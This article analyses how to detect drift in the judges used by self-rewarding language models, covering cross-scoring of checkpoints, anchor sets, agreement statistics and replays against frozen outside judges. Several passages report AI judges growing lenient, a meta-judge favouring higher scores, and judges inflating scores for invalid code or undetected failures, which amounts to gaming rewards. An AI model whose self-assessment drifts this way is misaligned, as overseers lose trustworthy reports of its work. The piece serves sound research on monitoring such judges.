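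The first judge should also score the same answers twice, to show how much its scores vary by chance. This variation can be very small. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge evaluated each of 10 fixed solutions 10 times, and its verdicts on whether a solution met the rubric's criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983. Ten solutions is a small sample, and a judge that scores out of five may well be less consistent than one that gives yes-or-no verdicts.

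The number of judge calls grows with the square of the number of versions. Zhou's training runs used 128 questions a round with four answers to each, or 512 answers. Li puts the price of one call to a strong commercial judge at $0.00156, for about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. Together these figures give a rough idea of the cost:

| Cells computed | Number of cells | Judge calls | Cost at Li's price |
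|---|---|---|---|
| 3 versions, full table | 9 | 4,608 | $7 |
| 20 versions, full table | 400 | 204,800 | $319 |
| 20 versions, skipping pairs more than four rounds apart | 160 | 81,920 | $128 |
| 5 of the 20 versions, evenly spaced | 25 | 12,800 | $20 |

A judge that writes a justification before its score would cost several times more. So would a judge that scores each answer three times, as Yuan and colleagues' judge did. Someone running saved checkpoints pays for computing time instead of calls, and also for storage, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. For the two or three rounds typical of self-rewarding experiments, producing the full table costs little compared with the training.

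Bader-Natal and Pollack describe several ways to save money in a long run, including a sliding window and a sample of versions. The window is a poor choice for measuring drift because it leaves out the comparison between the first judge and the last. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of leaving out pairs that are far apart in training. They used generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. They saved 20 checkpoints of each from a single run and matched every generator against every discriminator. A generator's average success against all the discriminators tracked the progress of training about as well as a standard measure of image quality, but the average stopped being informative when they left out the far-apart pairs. A chess-style rating system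 still worked because it takes account of each opponent's strength. That system can't be applied directly to self-rewarding models, because it needs to know who won each match. A discriminator wins or loses by being right or wrong about whether an image is real, but there is no comparable way to establish whether a judge was right to give an answer a 4.

Sampling only a few versions could miss a judge that changes and then changes back between them. Coevolution researchers call this cycling when it repeats, and Bader-Natal and Pollack demonstrate it with a population that plays rock-paper-scissors.

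The old judge can also miss an improvement if it already scored the earlier answers near the maximum. Fetanat trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, then had several fixed scorers grade the same saved answers. A problem counted as solved if a scorer accepted at least one of 32 answers to it. In mathematics, the scorers put the untrained model between 61% and 65%. They all found gains of 28 to 33 percentage points and differed by at most 1.1 points on any one trained model. In code, two language-model judges already put the untrained model above 95%, so neither could report a gain of even 5 points. Their estimates of the gain for three trained models ranged from 0.24 to 1.43 points, and they ranked the models differently. If these scorers had been successive versions of one judge, the part of the rise attributed to the answers would have been nearly the same in mathematics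 whichever version measured it. In code, it would have been small and unreliable, however much the programs had improved.

### A fixed judge whose fail rate moved

A study of virtual try-on shows how hard it is to interpret verdicts without such a table. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter image model to produce a picture of a given person wearing a given garment. GPT-5-mini was the judge throughout, so this was not self-rewarding training. In one of the reward designs they compared, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric of pass-or-fail items for each pairing of person and garment, then checked the pictures against it.

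The share of items that GPT-5-mini failed went down and then up. As a separate measure, the table gives the number of errors, weighted by severity, that a larger model, GPT-5, found in test pictures.

| Point in training | Rubric items failed | Errors per test picture |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11% | 6.02 |
| Steps 6 to 19 | 14% | |
| Step 40 | 3% | 5.06 |
| Step 60 | 15% | 5.60 |
| End of the run | 19% | |

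On a 37-item rubric, the length of one that Ikezogwo and colleagues analyse, this would mean about four failures at the start, one at step 40 and seven at the end. They conclude that the judge "gives different verdicts on similar-quality outputs at different points in training", and that the reward is therefore non-stationary, meaning the same picture would receive a different reward at a different time.

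The fail rates alone can't show that the judge changed, because each comes from pictures made at a different step of training. A judge with fixed weights and a fixed prompt gets no information about which step a picture came from, so if its verdicts move by more than chance, the simplest explanation is that the pictures changed. The error counts suggest that they did. Errors fell by about 16% up to step 40 and rose by about 11% over the next 20 steps, and the fail rate moved in the same directions. (The 5.06 appears to come from the same test set as the other two counts, in which the garments were photographed flat.) Ikezogwo and colleagues say that the judge passed nearly everything at step 40 because the model had improved. They also found that training with this reward blurred the details of garments.

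Their interpretation better fits one detail at step 60, when the test pictures had fewer errors than at the start (5.60 against 6.02) yet the judge failed slightly more items. But on a second test set, in which the garments were photographed on a person, GPT-5 counted 5.49 errors before training and 5.53 at step 60. By that measure the pictures were back to their starting quality, and the fail rate was also roughly back to its starting level. The remaining difference in the fail rate could also be chance. If each step used 24 pictures, as in another of their runs, the fail rate for the first five steps is based on only 120 pictures, drawn from perhaps 15 pairings of person and garment.

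The rubric is another possible cause. GPT-5-mini wrote a new one for each pairing, so the standard could have varied from step to step even with the same judge. Ikezogwo and colleagues also mention that the service behind GPT-5-mini might have changed during the run. But a change large enough to explain the fail rates would probably have disturbed their other runs too, if those took place over the same period, and the reward in their preferred design stayed slightly above its starting level to the end.

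The evidence on balance suggests that the pictures changed. Rescoring saved pictures from each stage in a single session, with their original rubrics, would mostly settle the question. If the pictures from step 40 still failed 3% of items and those from step 60 still failed 15%, the pictures would be the cause. If the gap disappeared, the judge must have changed.

Their results also include two judges' scores for two versions of the image model, which form a small cross-scoring table. For garments photographed on a person, GPT-5's error counts were almost the same for the untrained model (5.49) and the one trained with rubrics (5.53). The counts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, showed a clear improvement, from 7.11 to 5.91. Each judge stayed fixed, but their scores support different conclusions about whether training helped. The answer part of a cross-scoring table therefore always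 measures improvement according to a particular judge.

### Why a higher score from the old judge may not mean better answers

In the worked example, the old judge scored the new answers 0.4 higher than the old ones. The judge was the same, so the answers must have changed. They may not have improved, though, because the new model learned from the old judge's choices, including its mistakes.

A simple model shows how much a judge's errors can inflate the scores of the answers it selects. Suppose that a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus an error, and that the judge repeats the error whenever it scores the same answer. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance across answers. When the judge picks the best of four answers, it selects for error as strongly as for quality, so on average only half of the winner's advantage is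 real. If training passes on both halves equally, a 0.4 rise in score includes only 0.2 of real improvement. Rescoring with the old judge is a good way to detect a change in the judge, but a poor way to confirm that the answers have improved, because the old judge repeats the errors that it selected for when choosing the training answers.

A fixed judge's scores can rise even when the answers do not improve. In Zhou's mathematics experiments, the frozen first judge accepted a larger share of wrong answers after training. A steady score from a fixed judge also does not mean that the answers have kept their quality. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reports on two trained checkpoints, one rewarded by running tests and the other by a strong AI judge. When they generated their code again, many of the new programs were invalid, yet the judge-based scores remained high. A simple syntax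 check, which involves no judge, exposed the problem.

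## What have fixed sets of test judgments shown?

Rescoring saved answers can reveal that a judge has changed, but determining whether it improved requires labels from outside the judge. An anchor set provides such labels, which people or programs assign before training begins. Researchers have tested successive judges on anchor sets in a few training runs. Most of the accuracy gains they found were smaller than the margin of error, but in one run the judge became much more lenient.

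### Building an anchor set

An anchor set needs prompts, two or more answers to each prompt, and labels showing which answers are better. People can supply the labels. For example, Yuan and colleagues held out 541 of the replies that people had written and ranked for Open Assistant. At an average of 2.85 ranked replies per prompt, that is about 190 prompts.

A developer can also create pairs of answers knowing in advance which is better. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a public test built from 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one, so a judge could not succeed just by recognizing the stronger writer. For general-knowledge questions, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code,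 they sampled several answers and used an answer key or unit tests to find one right and one wrong. Some pairs differ very little. In one, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition and the wrong one says entanglement, and a reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47.

The set should include both clear cases and close calls, because clear cases alone leave little room to detect improvement and results on near-ties alone mostly reflect guessing. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their Gemma judge on pairs of arguments that people had rated from 0 to 1. Before training, the judge chose the argument people had rated higher in 55.0% of pairs with ratings within 0.25 of each other and 93.3% of pairs with ratings more than 0.75 apart, counting only verdicts that did not depend on the order of the arguments. The answers also need to cover the range of scores,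 since a judge that has stopped failing bad answers can't be detected with a set of good ones.

Filtering test pairs for reliable labels tends to remove the close calls. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a self-rewarding loop in which the model compares single steps of mathematical solutions. They tested the judge on 500 pairs of steps, keeping only pairs on which OpenAI's o1 model agreed with a separate reward model and gave the same verdict whichever step came first. The first judge was already right on 92.8% of these pairs at 7 billion parameters, and on 95.6% at 72 billion.

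Training should never use the anchor items, including their prompts. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of right and wrong answers, then tested them on new answers. The judges did worse when the questions were also new. An anchor set that reuses training prompts would therefore make a judge look better than it is on new ones. The base model may also have seen public test sets during its original training, which could raise the accuracy of every version of the judge. This would not necessarily create a trend between versions, but it would make one harder to see.

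Even a well-built fixed set can become a poorer test of the judge as the model's answers change. Singh and colleagues divided the models that wrote the answers into weak ones, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems, and strong ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Every judge they trained on the weak models' answers to these problems was less accurate on the strong models' answers. Judges trained on strong answers coped better with the opposite shift. If a self-rewarding model improves, its answers move from weak to strong while the fixed set stays the same. The judge's accuracy on that set could then hold steady while its accuracy on the model's new answers falls.

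A set can also become too easy. The best reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 averaged about 70% on RM-Bench. In *J-Zero* (2026), Chu, Jeon and colleagues began training with a judge that already scored 92.6%. People's idea of a good answer may change too, so Li suggests refreshing the anchors periodically. Results on new items can't be compared with earlier results unless the earlier judges score those items as well, which is another reason to keep every checkpoint.

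### Measuring agreement

Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the labels. Guessing gives 50%. When there are no ties, Kendall's tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 80% means a tau of 0.6. Spearman's correlation, which also runs from 1 to −1, gives extra weight to answers that are far out of place:

1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of answers to a prompt, and d is the difference between an answer's place in the judge's ranking and its place in the human one. Suppose people rank three replies A, B, C and the judge ranks them B, A, C. Two of the three pairs agree, so the accuracy is 67% and tau is 0.33. The values of d are 1, 1 and 0, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.5. Exact match, a stricter measure, is the share of prompts on which the whole order agrees, so this prompt would count as a failure.

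All of these measures depend on whether the researcher counts ties as half right, counts them as wrong or leaves them out.

The number of pairs limits how precise any figure can be. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 170 pairs and an accuracy of 55%, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points either way. Larger sets have smaller margins. *JudgePanel* (2026) gives the sizes of several public sets, including JudgeBench (620 pairs), RewardBench (2,985) and PPE (16,038). For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the margins on these three would be about 3.1, 1.4 and 0.6 points.

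Comparing two versions of a judge is more precise when both score the same pairs, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If, out of n pairs, the new version corrects b of the old version's errors and gets c wrong that the old one got right, accuracy changes by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues made this comparison for their Gemma judge and found that its accuracy barely changed in training, with a 95% interval of −0.5 to +0.1 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would have given a margin of error of about 1.3 points instead of 0.3. The method requires the individual verdicts, or at least the number that changed, but papers on self-rewarding models usually report only the accuracies.

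### Small gains in the original experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested each version of their judge on the held-out Open Assistant replies. The first column of results is for a model trained on the seed data to answer prompts, without any judging examples.

| | No judging examples | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Exact match | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
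| Spearman's correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Share of answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |

The seed examples for judging raised accuracy by 13.6 points. Two rounds of self-rewarding training, with no new judging examples, added another 3.0 points, a gain that is more surprising but less certain.

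The 190 or so prompts must have yielded at least 510 pairs, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The true margin is somewhat wider because pairs from the same prompt share replies, so a judge that overrates one reply can get two pairs wrong. The gain of 3.0 points amounts to about 15 pairs. Chance is a poor explanation for the gain if M3 corrected 15 of M1's verdicts and changed no others, but it could account for the gain if M3 changed more than about 12% of all verdicts, correcting some and making others wrong. That much change would not be unusual. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for computer-use tasks, found that rerunning the same judge on the same input reversed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

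All five measures in the table rose from M1 to M2, which makes a real improvement more likely. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures all come from the same verdicts.

The last row shows that a perfect score was only a weak sign that a reply had been ranked first. With an average of 2.85 replies per prompt, about 35% of all replies were ranked first, so a judge that gave 5s at random would have scored about 35%, compared with 43.2% for M3. The slight fall from M2 could easily be chance, since the margin of error would be about 4 points even if the judge had given a 5 to all 541 replies.

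From these figures, the judges also seem to have often given two replies the same score. On a prompt with three replies, a random order without ties would match the human order one time in six, or 17%. M3 exactly matched the human order on only 14.3% of prompts, though its pairwise accuracy was far better than chance. Without ties, an accuracy of 81.7% would mean a tau of about 0.63, nearly twice the reported 0.324. If ties were common, part of the rise in accuracy could reflect how often each judge gave tied scores and how the researchers counted them.

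Judging accuracy showed no clear trend in Zhang and colleagues' mathematics loop. After the seed examples, the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy over the four versions was 92.8%, 91.6%, 92.0% and 92.2%. For the 72-billion judge it was 95.6%, 95.8%, 95.2% and 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues describe accuracy as rising, dipping slightly and recovering, and they attribute the recovery to the model's growing skill at mathematics. But the largest change after the seed examples is six pairs out of 500, or 1.2 points, and the margin of error for the smaller judge is about 2.4 points. The results are equally consistent with a judge whose accuracy never changed over those versions. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, most of the improvement came from the labelled examples, before which the smaller model was right on only 57.2% of the pairs.

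### Training the judge on its own ratings

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tried to improve the judge directly. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round, the model wrote seven answers to each prompt and judged every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most. The same model, acting as a "meta-judge", then compared pairs of judgments of that answer, reading each pair in both orders, and decided which judgment applied the rubric more accurately. The researchers used DPO to train the model to write judgments like the one that did best in these comparisons and unlike the one that did worst. They trained the judge this way for two rounds, then trained only the answers for two more.

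The judge soon became more lenient. Its mean score on the original Llama model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7, about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the top of the scale. This happened because the meta-judge favoured higher scores. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, so by then nearly every training pair with different scores trained the model to score higher. The meta-judge also came to favour whichever judgment it read first. When the scores were equal, it chose the first judgment 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

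The researchers tested accuracy against two sets of labels. For the first, the original Llama model wrote two answers to each prompt and GPT-4 chose the better one. The researchers kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict regardless of which answer came first. The second set had 580 human-ranked Open Assistant replies to 190 prompts. The table counts a tie as half an agreement, and the tie rates are calculated from the paper's figures with and without ties.

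| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Ties | Agreement with people | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 51.5% | 17% | 63.2% | 10% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 10% | 57.7% | 35% |
| Round 2 | 55.1% | 23% | 66.6% | 9% |
| Round 3 | 58.6% | 23% | 63.4% | 12% |
| Round 4 | 57.4% | 22% | 63.0% | 13% |

Agreement with GPT-4 was higher after every round than at the start, but the figures in the table span only 7.1 points, less than the 7.5-point margin of error for any single figure. For comparison, the researchers also ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop without the meta-judge, and its agreement with GPT-4 ranged from 52.7% to 56.5%. With ties left out, the judge with meta-judge training agreed with GPT-4 59.5% of the time after the last round, compared with 53.1% for the ordinary loop, a difference still within the margin. All of these judges agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often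 than chance.

The paper also reports a more impressive result, though not on a fixed test. Each judge ranked seven answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 then compared the top-ranked answer with the bottom-ranked one. Excluding ties, agreement rose from 73.5% before the first round to 79.3% after the fourth. Because the pairs depended on each judge's own rankings, a judge could score higher if its pairs had a wider gap in quality, which would make them easier for GPT-4 to call. The loop without a meta-judge finished at 78.4%, so adding the meta-judge made little difference by the end.

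Agreement with human rankings fell in the first round, peaked at 66.6% in the second and ended at 63.0%, almost exactly where it had started. Much of the early fall came from ties, which rose to 35% on the human replies. With about 600 pairs, the margin of error is roughly 4 points, so the rise between rounds 1 and 2 is probably real, but the later fall of 3.6 points could be chance. The researchers suspect that the judge was adapting to the model's own answers, which had grown less like human replies. The gain may also have faded because judge training stopped after round 2. The comparison loop doesn't settle the question, because its agreement with people also peaked in round 2, at 64.1%, and ended at 61.5%, even though it never trained the judge.

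### How a judge can become more accurate and more lenient

The meta-rewarded judge agreed with people most in round 2, when its scores were also far more generous than at the start. Both can happen together because pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while leniency depends on their level. For example, a judge that once gave the worse of two answers 4.2 and the better one 4.0 might now give them 4.6 and 4.8, raising both scores and correcting their order.

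Li's tests of commercial judges show that a larger shift in mean score need not mean a larger change in the pattern of scores. Li had several judges score about 1,500 answers for helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing one version of Google's Gemini with another raised the mean by 0.064, and the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.88. Giving the original version a stricter prompt moved the mean further, lowering it by 0.152, but preserved the pattern slightly better, with a correlation of 0.90. Even so, the original and strict judges gave identical scores to only 45% of the answers, so counting identical scores alone would have made it seem that the judge's assessment of most answers had changed.

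Meta-judge training could have increased both accuracy and leniency. The meta-judge was told to prefer the judgment that applied the rubric better, which should reward accuracy, but it also preferred high scores, which rewarded leniency. As the preference for high scores took over, the model would have learned less about the rubric from the training pairs. The tie rates partly fit this explanation. On the original Llama model's answers, ties rose from 10% to 23% between the first round and the second, as expected if scores were bunching near 5, but on the human replies they fell from 35% to 9%.

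Averaging many scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge's leniency. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, found that the models' scores were repeatable but "wrong in a judge-specific direction". Subtracting each judge's average bias reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

A developer can measure leniency separately, as the average gap between the judge's scores and the labels on a common scale. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, measured the leniency of five judges this way. The gap between the most and least lenient was about a third of the range of ability among the models tested. After the researchers subtracted each judge's estimated leniency, the judges were nearly interchangeable. Rankings alone, such as those from Open Assistant, aren't enough for this correction because they don't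 include the score each answer deserves.

### A judge that learned to discount style

Chu and colleagues trained the judge in J-Zero for ten rounds, longer than any of the runs above. J-Zero is not a self-rewarding model in the strict sense, because the judge is a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. One language model, the Challenger, writes tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them and trains on the judge's scores. The judge itself trains on pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, not by the judge's scores. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, since only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above the Solver's direct answer.

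The anchor set was RM-Bench, which contains each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each prompt therefore has nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, both answers have the same style in the normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a judge that relies on length or formatting will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

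| RM-Bench pairs | First judge | Last judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.40% | 96.66% | −0.74 |
| Normal | 95.4% | 95.4% | +0.01 |
| Hard | 85.08% | 89.85% | +4.77 |
| Average | 92.61% | 93.95% | +1.34 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge became a stronger reward model, and they do not consider the small loss on easy pairs meaningful. The judge's accuracy rose when style pointed to the wrong answer, fell slightly when style pointed to the right one, and did not improve when style gave no clue. This is what one would expect if the judge had given less weight to style, which is a case of reweighting. The change helped here, but the average alone would not have shown what kind of change it was.

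General knowledge accounts for nearly 70% of the overall gain on RM-Bench, which averages four subject areas equally. Accuracy rose by 3.70 points in general knowledge, 1.24 in mathematics, 0.34 in code and 0.10 in safety. But general knowledge is a small part of the test, with only 129 prompts and nine closely related comparisons for each. The 3.70-point rise is a net change of about 43 comparisons out of 1,161. The average rose in every round, which is unlikely to happen by chance, but a gain of this size needs to be confirmed on a larger set of prompts.

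It is also unclear what the judge learned from. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in the judge's training pairs. In the first round, Claude preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time, but preferred the assembled answer to the direct one only 21.1% of the time. Judged by Claude's preferences, only about 55% of that round's labels were right. The assembled answers first won more than half of their comparisons in the fourth round and later won 70% to 80%. The judge's RM-Bench average rose even while many of its training labels were doubtful. This may be because the instructions for assembling an answer said to avoid unnecessary length, so those pairs could have taught the judge to discount length whether or not the assembled answer was better.

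### Why a few rounds say little about thirty

The judging accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' model rose by 1.7 points and then by 1.3. At that pace it would pass 100% within 15 more rounds, so the rise must eventually slow down or reverse. If each later gain were about three-quarters of the one before, as the second was, accuracy would level off near 86%. But the uncertainty in each gain is larger than the gain itself, so a plateau at M3 or a decline after it would fit the data just as well. Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to saturate in realistic settings, and they list as a limitation that they ran only three iterations in a single setting.

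A slow decline can also be too small to detect in a short run. A judge that loses half a point of accuracy per round would lose 1.5 points after three rounds, well within the margin of error for 500 pairs, but 15 points after thirty rounds.

Chu and colleagues repeated the J-Zero run with a frozen judge. For the first three rounds, the Solver improved almost as much as it did with a judge that kept training. After that, the frozen-judge version levelled off while the other kept improving through round ten, a difference that a short experiment would have missed. The frozen-judge version finished 1.7 points behind on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points behind on open-ended ones. Two earlier self-training methods they tested peaked in the second round and then declined.

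The number of rounds is a poor measure of how much a judge has trained, because rounds differ greatly in size. In J-Zero, the judge trained for eight steps of 64 pairs in each round, or about 5,100 pairs over all ten rounds. Yuan and colleagues used 6,942 pairs in the single round from M2 to M3.

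## What does comparison with a frozen outside judge show?

An anchor set covers only the answers someone has labelled, and a model in training soon writes answers unlike them. A frozen reference judge can grade anything the model writes. Researchers can therefore compare the model's judgments with the reference judge's on the answers the model is training on, though this means relying on a second model's verdicts. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4 to label one fixed set of pairs. More recent studies have consulted an outside judge throughout a training run.

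### Replaying every judge call

In *DRACO*, the model Qwen3.6-27B learns to carry out tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. In one task, it must accept every pending payment request from coworkers and friends. The model attempts each task six times, and a judge checks every attempt against a list of criteria, such as whether the model approved only eligible requests. The judge marks each criterion as pass, fail or "not applicable". With p passes and f fails, the reward is (p − f)/(p + f), so an attempt that passes five criteria and fails one earns 4/6, or 0.67.

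GPT-5.4 judged the attempts, and the researchers wanted to know what they would lose by letting the model in training judge itself. They saved every request to GPT-5.4 and later sent it, word for word, to that model. Requests from step N went to the checkpoint from step N − 1, the model that had made those attempts. The checkpoint answered each request in a single call, without reasoning first. Comparing a self-judged run with a GPT-5.4-judged run would not have isolated the judging, because each judge would have shaped a different model.

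Over 100 steps and 60,689 verdicts, the model agreed with GPT-5.4 89.4% of the time. A judge that always answered "pass" would have agreed 72.0% of the time. When the two disagreed, the model was usually more lenient. It passed 4,817 of the 15,840 criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed (30.4%), but failed only 560 of the 43,706 that GPT-5.4 had passed (1.3%).

The model's verdicts also became more lenient relative to GPT-5.4's as training went on. In this table, the false-pass rate treats every criterion GPT-5.4 failed as one that should fail. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

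| | First quarter of training | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| False-pass rate | 22.1% | 34.9% |
| Criteria that GPT-5.4 failed | 31.5% | 23.8% |
| False passes as a share of all verdicts | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Agreement fell by less than two points, even though the false-pass rate rose by more than half, because GPT-5.4 failed fewer criteria as the model improved. A false pass can occur only where GPT-5.4 gave a fail. If GPT-5.4 had kept failing 31.5% of criteria, the later false-pass rate would have lowered agreement to about 86%. The "always pass" judge would have matched GPT-5.4 about 67% of the time at first and 74% by the end, so the model's lead over it shrank from about 24 points to 15. These figures assume that about 2% of verdicts were "not applicable" throughout, as in the run as a whole.

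The false-fail rate, the share of GPT-5.4's passes that the model failed, stayed flat and below 5% at every step. Tracking the two error rates separately would have revealed the change, which someone tracking only agreement would probably have dismissed as noise.

The researchers regard leniency as the safer kind of error because it narrows the gaps between attempts' scores instead of reordering them. That is true only if the false passes are spread evenly across attempts. Suppose attempt A fails one of six criteria and attempt B fails three, and GPT-5.4 scores them 0.67 and 0. A lenient judge that catches A's one failure but misses all three of B's would score them 0.67 and 1, ranking the worse attempt first. Kendall's tau between the two judges' rankings of the six attempts would show how often this happened, which agreement on single criteria cannot.

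A lenient self-judge can still be useful. The researchers also trained the model with itself as the judge, and measured success with unit tests that were not used in the reward. The untrained model solved 69.4% of 168 held-out tasks. Training raised this to 85.3% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and to 79.3% with the model judging itself in single calls. Self-judging reached 81.1% when the model reasoned before judging and a criterion had to pass three times out of three.

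### Had the judge changed?

The higher false-pass rate may not come from judge drift, because the attempts and the criteria also changed from step to step. The researchers say that later steps required finer distinctions among fewer failures, and they attribute the slight fall in agreement to this. It could also explain the rise in false passes. If the model mostly stopped making mistakes it could recognize, a growing share of the remaining failures would be ones it could not detect, and even a judge with fixed weights would pass failures at a higher rate.

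Having each checkpoint judge attempts from every stage of training would separate judge drift from the change in the attempts, but in the replay each checkpoint judges only attempts from its own stage. The researchers could fill part of this gap by sending the judging requests from the last quarter of training to an early checkpoint, which would take about 2,400 calls at 96 attempts a step. If the early checkpoint also passed about 35% of the late failures, the judge had not become more lenient.

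GPT-5.4's mistakes also make the figures harder to interpret. Suppose it wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that deserve a pass, and the model rightly passes all of that 3%. As real failures become rarer, these mistakes would grow from about 7% of GPT-5.4's fails in the first quarter to 10% in the last. The measured false-pass rate would then rise by almost 3 points even if neither judge changed. The researchers had no human labels to check GPT-5.4 against, and they describe their figures as measuring "agreement with it, not correctness".

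Training on self-assigned verdicts did not cause the rise, because GPT-5.4 almost certainly supplied the rewards in the replayed run. The paper never says this outright, but GPT-5.4 handled all the reward operations in the main experiments, the saved requests contain its proposed criteria, and the researchers contrast the replay with "a fully self-judged run". If the judge did become more lenient, it did so as a side effect of learning to do the tasks, through the shared weights. GPT-5.4 was also penalizing failures that the model would have passed. A self-rewarding run has no such correction, so its judge might drift faster, but the replay cannot show whether it would.

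### Writing the criteria as well as applying them

A judge in this system also writes the criteria. It proposes some for each task, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list for all six attempts. The researchers replayed the requests for these steps at 11 points in the run and had a third model, Claude Sonnet, match the two judges' criteria by meaning. Two judges can reasonably choose different criteria, so the researchers also compared GPT-5.4's criteria with a second set it wrote for the same task.

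| | Share of GPT-5.4's criteria that the model also had | Share of the model's criteria that GPT-5.4 also had |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Writing, GPT-5.4 against itself | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Merging | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Merging, GPT-5.4 against itself | 0.55 | 0.57 |

When writing criteria, the model missed most of what GPT-5.4 would have checked. When merging criteria, it kept most of the ones GPT-5.4 kept but discarded too few of the others, leaving 15.3 per group of attempts compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3. The share of the model's criteria that GPT-5.4 also had fell during training, from 0.44 to 0.33 for writing and from 0.57 to 0.36 for merging. The 89% agreement rate on GPT-5.4's criteria is therefore weak evidence of the standard the model would apply if it chose its own criteria.

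Extra criteria matter only if they affect the reward. A criterion that all six attempts pass cannot distinguish between them, and the training method drops it. In the model's merged lists, 31.3% of the criteria had at least one failing attempt, compared with 46.5% in GPT-5.4's. The researchers conclude that the extra criteria make the list longer without making the reward more informative. By these averages, though, the model's longer list would have about 4.8 criteria that distinguish between attempts, and GPT-5.4's about 2.9. Overlap may be the more serious problem because two criteria with nearly the same meaning penalize one mistake twice.

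The comparisons of GPT-5.4 with itself rest on only 24 pairs of lists for writing and 14 for merging. For writing, the two lists came from different attempts at a task, which could have made GPT-5.4's criteria vary. The model also had an advantage because it was extending and merging GPT-5.4's proposals. It might have diverged more if it had started from its own.

### A check every ten steps

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an outside judge to monitor a model that does train on its own verdicts. They trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters to fix software bugs. Automated tests check whether a fix works, but every failed attempt scores zero, however close it came. In their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the current model compares pairs of its own failed attempts and picks the one that made more useful progress. It can see a correct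 solution while judging, but not while attempting the fix. Its preferences raise or lower a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15. A working fix earns 1, so the model's verdicts can never put a failed attempt above a successful one.

Every ten steps, the researchers drew 200 recent comparisons and had Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, judge the same pairs. They measured agreement by macro F1. For each possible verdict ("A is better" or "B is better"), F1 is

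2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

For each verdict, A or B, precision is the share of the model's verdicts that Kimi shared, and recall is the share of Kimi's verdicts that the model shared. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for A and B. When A and B win about equally often, macro F1 is close to the plain agreement rate, and guessing gives about 0.5. Macro F1 mostly stayed between 0.6 and 0.7, so the two judges disagreed on roughly a third of pairs for most of the run. It slipped at later checkpoints.

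With 200 pairs, the margin of error on one check is about 6.6 points, so a single low reading means little. Averaging ten consecutive checks would cut the margin to about 2 points, enough to detect a gradual decline, but Wu and colleagues report no test of the trend. The pairs also changed during training. In the 14-billion-parameter runs, more attempts hit the step limit over time, so the judge received a different mix of failures. The later pairs might also have been harder for Kimi to judge, which could be checked by getting a second Kimi verdict on each pair.

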